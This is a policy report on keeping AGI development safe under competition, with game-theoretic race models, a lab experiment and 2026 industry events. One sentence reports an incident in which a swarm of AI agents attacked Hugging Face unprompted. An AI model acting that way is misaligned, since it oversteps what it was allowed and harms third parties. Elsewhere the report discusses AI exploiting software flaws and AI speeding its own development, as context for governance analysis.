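# Keeping AGI development safe under competition, dual-use capability and deep uncertainty

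## The problem: competing developers, dangerous uses and unknown outcomes

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and their governments want it first. AGI governance covers the laws, contracts, company policies and agreements between states that people have proposed or adopted to keep this effort from ending in disaster. Governing AGI is hard because the developers compete with one another, the abilities they are building can be used for harm as well as good, and the people involved disagree about how large the danger is and when it will come.

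### AGI and the frontier in late 2026

AGI has no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and that these tend to reflect the features of each company's own product. Depending on the definition, a contract or law that takes effect "at AGI" could do so years earlier or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to people forecasting different things.

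The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers at or near it include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba in China. On 29 September 2026, the five American developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord carries no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

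Competing developers are releasing new models quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The Hindi daily Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models from those three companies and Meta in the year to 18 November.

A count of releases is a poor measure of ability. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, looked more closely at the pace of progress by spending eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Lorica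 (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. In its full form, no human takes part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

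### Racing

A company or state is racing when it develops AI faster, or with less safety work, than it would choose to if a rule held its rivals to the same choice. For example, two developers, A and B, might each have a new model ready for sale. Both would like three more months of testing if the other also waits, but both know that whoever sells first will take most of the customers. The table shows invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

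| | B tests for three months | B releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests for three months | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by testing. So A releases either way, B does the same, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Joint release is the only equilibrium in this table, meaning the only outcome where neither party gains by changing course alone. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, would help A out of it, but knowing more about B's plans would not.

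The result depends on the size of the risk to the developer itself. An accident could also ruin the company that caused it, and if that danger is large enough, the company can do better by waiting, even while a rival presses on. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that adjust their speed over time under a shared risk of disaster. Of the two equilibria they compare, only racing is possible when the risk is low, and only restraint when it is high. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

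The table also leaves out everyone except A and B. An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides, such as smoke from a factory. If a developer moves too fast and a catastrophe follows, its rivals lose their businesses too, and people who never bought the product also suffer. Gan uses the term hazard externality for the part of the danger that a developer creates for others by moving fast and doesn't consider when choosing its speed.

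People inside the companies describe the pressure in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter otherwise scornful of the company's talk of restraint. Prospectuses list risks exhaustively, but a false statement in one carries legal risk, unlike a false statement in an open letter.

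Developers gain sales by being ahead. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of the company's own business customers, found that weekly requests to frontier models per active user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold.

### Dual-use capability

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The standard example is finding software flaws. If a model reads the code of a hospital's records system and finds a way past the password check, the same output can help a maintainer fix the flaw or a thief break in.

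Frontier models already have this ability. Dawn Song, a computer scientist and vice-president at Meta, wrote in a comment on the July statement that AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

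A developer could try to train the ability away, but defenders would lose it too. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, goes only to organisations it has vetted, according to TecAdmin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. There is more reason to expect this in software than in biology. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, say attackers may have the advantage with engineered viruses, because protective equipment and other defences might not be ready in time.

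### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the problem, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A fire insurer faces milder uncertainty because it can use long records to estimate roughly how many houses will burn, even though it cannot tell which ones. There are no such records for AGI.

Expert estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites surveys with a median estimate of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Fist and Khan note that OpenAI has aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, and OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it plausible that progress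 up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

People who have seen the same evidence still disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Disagreement about the remedy is greater. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

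In arguments of this kind, risk is usually measured as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard. The probability of catastrophe grows a little more slowly than this sum, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred. In an example from Gan, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. At the same rate for five years, the probability would be about 45 percent.

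Taking twice as long over the same development reduces the total risk only if the average monthly hazard falls by more than half. In Gan's baseline case, slowing down does reduce the total, because safety research has longer to build up before each new level of capability. But if all the danger came from models in use, at a constant rate, slower development would increase the total risk. So the parties can disagree about whether slowing down raises or lowers the risk, as well as by how much.

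### How the conditions worsen one another

Uncertainty about danger makes speed easier to justify. If everyone accepted that the next model carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, an executive who wanted to cut testing short would have to defend taking that risk. With no accepted number, the same executive can sincerely believe the risk is low, and whoever asks for delay bears the burden of proof. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Uncertainty about the danger also leads people to doubt the motives for regulation. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

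Rivalry, in turn, slows efforts to reduce the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example, because this happened even though Anthropic had been unusually open with its assessors. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the material was commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the dangers worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

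His second reason may well be sound. In a race, evidence that development is becoming dangerous can also show developers how to speed it up. The problem is that a developer can then have a safety reason to withhold what outsiders need to judge safety.

Secrecy about the models themselves also makes restraint harder to sustain. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October, according to The Indian Express. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to observe a new capability, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

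Dual-use capability draws states into the competition. A government that expects AI to find vulnerabilities in its adversary's networks and its own has a reason to want that AI first, whatever the commercial prospects. Amodei opposes stopping development partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington. This fear limits how long anyone can proceed carefully. Lifland argues that the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, and concludes that an international agreement is likely required.

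### Distributing the gains and securing safety

The debate over AGI includes two questions that are easy to confuse: who receives the gains, and whether development produces those gains without a catastrophe.

Early proposals focused largely on sharing the gains from AGI. The best known is the windfall clause, a developer's commitment to give away part of any extremely large profits. This emphasis made sense at the time because nobody knew which company would win, so each could promise, at almost no present cost, a share of profits it would probably never earn. Sharing could also help safety indirectly, because a company has less reason to rush for profits it must divide. There was less that developers could do about safety directly. Looking back at the 2023 calls for a pause, Amodei doubts that anyone could have used the extra time well, since the models of the time could not act coherently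 in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks.

The table of the two developers shows the indirect benefit. Suppose A and B sign a binding contract to pool their scores and take half each. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 2.5 by testing and 2 by releasing. Testing is now the better choice for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so neither has a reason to race.

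A and B cannot learn from the contract whether three months of testing is enough. The contract does not stop a thief from copying the model and using it to attack a hospital, and it does not bind a third developer or a foreign government. Both companies still leave the danger to the public out of their calculations, and if the catastrophe happens, they will have nothing left to divide under the contract.

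A company could also introduce AGI without an accident and keep nearly all of the benefit. Fist and Khan see a version of this risk in developers' existing practice of using their best models internally for weeks or months before release. If progress speeds up, the same delay would mean a much larger gap in ability between internal and public models, which could give a single company a large advantage over everyone else in cyber operations or persuasion.

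## How competition lowers safety: the models

In the table of two developers, A and B could only test or release. Real developers can also reduce their precautions gradually, with each reduction making a disaster somewhat more likely. Several researchers have built mathematical models of that choice. The models are useful for identifying which features of a competition make it dangerous, but much less useful for predicting how dangerous it will be, because nobody has measured most of their inputs.

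### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later papers extend. N developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, its skill at building AI, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins.

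The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works without disaster, so the chance of disaster is 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this chance, because the losers never finish their AIs.

A developer that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would lose all its customers to the winner has high enmity in this sense, even if it bears its rivals no ill will.

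The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a competitor's score by at most 1. That rarely changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including its own. All developers then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/N. Now let one of them lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the cut gains it εes/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if this developer wins, which costs it ε/N. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

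s = μ/(eN)

whenever this is below 1, and complete safety otherwise. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(eN). With two developers, μ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50 percent. With five developers it is 80 percent. With two developers and half the enmity it is zero.

Adding developers lowers safety here because each is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter, while the advantage from cutting corners, ε/μ, stays the same. Lower enmity improves safety because a developer gains less by beating a rival who would have succeeded anyway. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a binding promise to give away part of the prize improves safety in this model by lowering enmity.

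Armstrong and his co-authors think policy can do little to change μ, because it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which neglecting safety speeds up development only a little.

### Knowing a rival's strength

One might expect developers to behave more sensibly when they know where they stand. In this model, knowledge generally makes them less careful.

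If each developer knows its own capability c but nobody else's, its safety level is c/(eN − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong developers can take precautions because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones skimp on safety to improve their chances. The average risk is higher than when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

If all developers know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best developer and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to set its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means s must be greater than Δ/e. So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e and stay ahead. With e = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the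 gap is zero, the leader takes no precautions.

Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| Developers | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
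| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. With high enmity and a wide range of capabilities, public knowledge is worse than private knowledge, because a close race between the top two is enough to make the leader reckless. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if every developer happens to be weak. With less enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the third row.

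The rule that more competitors mean more danger also has an exception when capabilities are private and μ is large, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer capable enough to win while being careful. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two developers to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to a little over 1 percent.

All this depends on a strong assumption, that the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up, apply it to two states, and let luck play a part. If state 1 has a net performance (capability minus safety) of k₁ and state 2 of k₂, state 1 wins with probability

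exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins about 62 percent of the time at m = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the earlier model returns.

Cutting corners is tempting only if it is likely to change who wins. In this model, risk provably rises with decisiveness when capabilities are unknown or private, unless risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, the proof shows only that risk is higher in a fully decisive contest than in one settled by a coin toss.

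Whether openness about capabilities helps also depends on how decisive the race is. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drop their precautions. The second effect is stronger in very decisive races, so public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge there, but safer in less decisive races. Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot this for one set of values (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9), and the switch comes at m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time. The warning that transparency intensifies a race therefore applies to races in which a modest lead nearly guarantees winning.

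The paper's historical cases illustrate the mechanism. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing any missiles, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the country was far behind. The United States rushed to build more, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to answer a programme whose progress it could not see. A handful of hand-picked cases can only be illustrations, which is how the paper presents them. The missile race was also largely about numbers of weapons rather than the safety of a new technology.

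The atomic bomb is a closer analogy to AGI. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and funding rose sharply. If decisiveness grows as the route to a technology becomes clearer, a race to AGI should become more dangerous as AGI gets nearer, which is also when knowing a rival's position is most likely to do harm.

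Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests, each relies partly on the other's precautions and cuts its own. When nobody knows either state's capability and enmity is at its maximum, counting the loser's precautions as much as the winner's in overall safety halves the safety level both choose, unless that level was capped at 1. This version is more realistic for AI companies, since a developer in third place can still train and release a dangerous model.

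### The price of one more month

These race models assume that any disaster happens once, at the finish, so they leave out how long development takes and what extra months of caution are worth. Gan builds his model around those extra months.

The race runs through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses what share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capability research means an earlier finish. A catastrophe caused by any one developer's models wipes out every developer's stake.

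The hazard at any moment comes partly from using a model of a given ability and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. At the baseline rate of learning, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay allows more time for this research but also lengthens exposure. At the baseline racing speed, one more month lowers the cumulative hazard by 10.8 percent through extra learning and raises it by 2.6 percent through extra exposure, a net reduction of a little over 8 percent. Gan calls this net reduction the value of a month, V. It applies when every developer takes the extra month, and it changes with the speed of development.

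The rest of the model needs six more symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | number of developers | 3 |
| r | discount rate: the fraction of value a developer loses when its payoff comes a month later | 0.25 percent a month |
| Π | the prize, which goes to the developer that wins commercial leadership | 3 times B |
| B | what each surviving developer is worth without the prize | sets the scale |
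| π | the prize as a share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.50 |
| κ | contest sensitivity: a one-month head start multiplies the odds against a rival by exp(κ) | 0.075 a month |

At κ = 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize by about 2.5. Against two rivals who are level with each other, a developer with that head start wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three start level.

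A developer that finishes at month T, with probability p of winning the prize, has a payoff of

(probability of no catastrophe) × exp(−rT) × (B + pΠ).

Suppose all N developers are moving at the same speed and one considers finishing a month earlier. Gan works out three effects of doing so, each as a proportion of that developer's payoff.

A developer's own models account for one Nth of the total hazard, so finishing earlier adds V/N to the hazard, and the developer loses that fraction of its payoff. Every other developer loses the same fraction, so the industry's losses add up to V, but the developer that caused them takes only its own share, one Nth, into account. The earlier date is worth r to that developer. Finishing earlier also raises its chance of winning, which was 1/N, by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this increase by the prize Π and dividing by the expected stake, B + Π/N,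 gives the gain as a proportion of the payoff, κ(N − 1)π/N.

The developer stops speeding up at the point where the loss equals the gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the bar that the value of a month has to clear before a racing developer accepts one more month of delay:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the developers take the extra month together. They save the whole of V without changing anyone's odds of winning the prize. The only drawback is that the payoff comes later, so the threshold for taking the extra month is r.

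In the baseline, Nr is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.50 = 0.075, or 7.5 percent. Of the 0.75 percent, 0.25 is plain discounting and 0.50 comes from each developer ignoring the others' losses. The full bar is therefore 8.25 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. If one more month of work would save 5 percent of hazard, all three developers would be better off under a rule requiring it, but none of them would take the extra month alone.

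### What racing costs in the model

Gan calculates the following outcomes using the same technology in each case. "Contest removed" means that a developer wins the prize by lottery, so moving faster doesn't improve its odds.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
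| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this table is the one the developers would choose if it bound them all. They would still want to take almost four times as long, even though the rule is based only on their own stakes and leaves out harm to the public.

The first row of the table is an input to the model, so the model is not evidence that racing ends in catastrophe three times out of four. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose staff chose them by judgement. He then assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and fitted κ so that the model reproduces that speed. The model also multiplies a company's odds by 2.5 for a year's lead, a figure that does not come from observing an AI market.

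The lower rows do follow from the model, but they depend on how much a month of safety work achieves. Gan based that value on another figure from the AI Futures Project, an example in which a strict regime of government-capped risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He assumed a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would have the same effect. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and in his calibration neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would slow down.

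The 0.06 percent figure is also somewhat doubtful because it depends on growth in compute that Gan assumes. With so little research, the takeoff finishes within 69 months only because compute doubles every six months, making it roughly 2,900 times larger by the end. Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers and the possibility that investors would stop paying for data centres whose owners had all but stopped improving their models.

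When safety research improves, racing developers speed up, which cancels part of the benefit. If they learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research, the probability of catastrophe at the old speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent.

### The contest and the harm to others

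Racing developers depart from the common rule for two reasons. They compete for the prize, and each ignores the harm it may cause others, which is called the hazard externality. How much of the danger is attributed to each cause depends heavily on which one is removed first. Gan reports in the abstract that removing the contest first closes over ninety percent of the gap in the baseline, but because of this dependence on order, the figure alone doesn't show that the profit motive causes most of the danger.

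The table gives the bar for one more month of delay and the resulting probability of catastrophe with each cause present or absent.

| | Developer counts all the hazard its research adds | Developer counts one third of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.25 percent; 6% | 0.75 percent; 12% |
| Speed improves the odds of the prize | 2.75 percent; 33% | 8.25 percent; 75% |

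Removing the contest from the race first lowers the probability from 75 percent to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

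The reason is that the two causes multiply. When a developer counts the full hazard, the contest adds 2.5 percent to its bar. When it counts only a third, the same contest adds 7.5 percent. Two-thirds of the 7.5 in the sum 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 is therefore there only because the developer ignores harm to its rivals. So a government could reduce either cause and weaken the other's effect as well. The 91 percent figure is correct for a narrow question, but I would not use it to argue that prizes matter ten times as much as liability.

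Gan repeats the exercise with a catastrophe probability of 25 percent at full speed. Racing developers still go faster than a common rule would allow, and the common rule still lowers the danger, from 25 to about 4 percent. The developers' bar is 1.7 percent a month, still 6.9 times that of the common rule. But the claim that the contest explains most of the gap no longer holds. The contest's share is 69 percent if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, averaging 44 percent.

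Assuming the lower danger also changes the fitted contest parameter, κ, to about 0.01, so a full year's lead improves a developer's odds by only about 12 percent. κ changes even though the market is the same in both cases, because it is fitted to whatever part of the assumed speed the rest of the model cannot explain. Any error in the assumed danger therefore also causes an error in κ.

This affects how one explains the behaviour of real companies. The developers in Gan's model know the hazard and act on it. If the hazard at full speed is 75 percent, only a strong contest can explain why anyone would go so fast. But if it is 10 percent, an extra month at the assumed racing speed lowers the risk by 0.63 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent that developers with no contest would need to justify waiting. They would go even faster than Gan assumes. The same is true of any full-speed hazard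 below about 11.8 percent. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but those are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is loose. Still, an executive who sincerely believes in a number of that size, and ignores what his rivals stand to lose, will hurry even if speed does not improve his odds of winning the prize. A common rule would still slow him down, because under it a month's delay is justified if it lowers the risk by only 0.25 percent.

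Takeoff length matters in a similar way. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed. With κ held at 0.075 instead, developers in a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the highest speed the model allows.

### More developers, more danger

If the prize, the contest sensitivity and the value of each developer without the prize stay fixed, the bar rises with the number of developers, N, from 5.0 percent a month for two to 8.25 for three and 10.6 for four. In the baseline, two developers use 11 percent of their compute for capability research and take almost 28 months, with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Three developers take 18 months, with a 75 percent probability, as before. Four use 95 percent, all the compute left after safety research, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent probability. With a single developer, the formula reduces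 to r, the same bar as under a common rule.

For those figures, Gan assumes that each of N developers contributes one Nth of the hazard, so a fourth competitor adds no danger unless it changes how fast the others go. He also tries assuming that each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The contest's part of the bar then peaks at three developers, and a fourth can lead each of them to slow down. Total danger still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five in every case he calculates, because there are more sources of it.

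*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that having more companies increases the danger, but its model differs from Gan's in two ways. Its companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas Gan fixes the safety share and has research compete with customers for resources. It also spreads a fixed pool of industry resources over more companies, whereas each newcomer in Gan's model brings its own compute. In the 2026 model, this fragmentation shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The result is easier to believe because two different models reach it, but both assume that being first is valuable and that a disaster would harm everyone, and the result depends on those assumptions.

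Their most interesting result is that, above a critical number of companies, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for the company that does so. Below that number, the expected payoff is positive. An invented example shows how continuing to race can be rational. AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every company 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whether or not one particular company takes part. The company that reaches AGI can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A company with a one-in-three chance of winning expects −60 if it joins, but −80 if it stays out, because a catastrophe would affect it anyway, so it is better off joining.

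Some heads of AI companies warn of disaster, ask for regulation and invest billions in development all at once. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, gives a reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches: "Because other firms are racing." The model's result fits that behaviour, but so does the simpler explanation that they want rules that favour their own company, and the model can't be used to determine which is correct.

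Whether limits on computing power help depends on the same cut-off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per company always bring AGI closer, but make it more dangerous on arrival only when the number of companies is above the cut-off. With fewer companies, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AGI safer, because developers can do more safety work while still racing. A cap on compute that makes sense for a crowded industry could therefore make AGI more dangerous if mergers bring the number of companies below the cut-off.

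Merging the developers lowers the threshold in Gan's formula, but it is not an obvious remedy because it also leaves fewer people in control of the technology and the gains from it, a drawback that these models leave out.

### Four quantities that governance can change

Governments can do little about how much skill matters relative to recklessness, or how quickly safety research yields results. They have more influence over the prize for winning, the share of harm that a developer bears, what rivals can observe, and whether a limit binds everyone.

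If the contest were half as sensitive to head starts, the three developers in Gan's model would spend 8 percent of their compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. The prize is what a developer gains by arriving first rather than later, and cutting it from a half to a quarter of everything at stake would have almost the same effect. Sharing profits reduces the prize, and so would making it easy for customers to switch to a better model released later.

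If a developer bore all the losses its speed imposes on the other developers, it would face the 2.75 percent bar, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33 percent even if the contest itself did not change. If it also had to account for losses to the public, it would slow down further.

How much rivals can observe is the hardest of the four to set correctly. Seeing that a competitor is close behind can make a developer reckless, especially when a small lead decides the race. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers need to see one another's progress in order to hold back. Gan calculates that in the limiting case, where everyone publishes every capability finding immediately, developers slow to the pace a common rule would set.

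The bar a developer applies depends on whether the limit binds everyone. If only one of the three developers limits itself, it achieves only about a quarter of what the same limit achieves when all three keep to it. Even after everyone has signed, each developer is still tempted to speed up in secret. At the slow pace of the common rule, a month of delay saves just 0.25 percent of hazard, and a developer that could cheat undetected would still apply its old bar of 8.25 percent.

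## What experiments, experts and the events of 2026 show about racing

In the race models, developers weigh their chances and act on the result, but there isn't much evidence yet on whether real people cut precautions when a rival is close. The best available evidence comes from a laboratory game, an expert survey and the companies' own behaviour in 2026.

### A race between paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the study. Each person played a company racing a randomly chosen opponent to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. They could then see each other's choice,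 earnings, risk and position.

Each player earned 1 unit (worth two pence) per round if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it took nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

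Choosing Unsafe also carried the risk of a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, but only for the winner, or for both players in a tie. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

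The table uses the paper's formulas to give the average total earnings of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, it is better to match the rival, so both players choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe can be stable outcomes, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Players who vary their choices can do better still. For example, against someone who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe move followed by Safe ones wins the race by half a step at little risk.

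From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Players in both risk groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

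The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference between this group and the 60 percent group is hard to interpret. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in choices is not statistically significant in the regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

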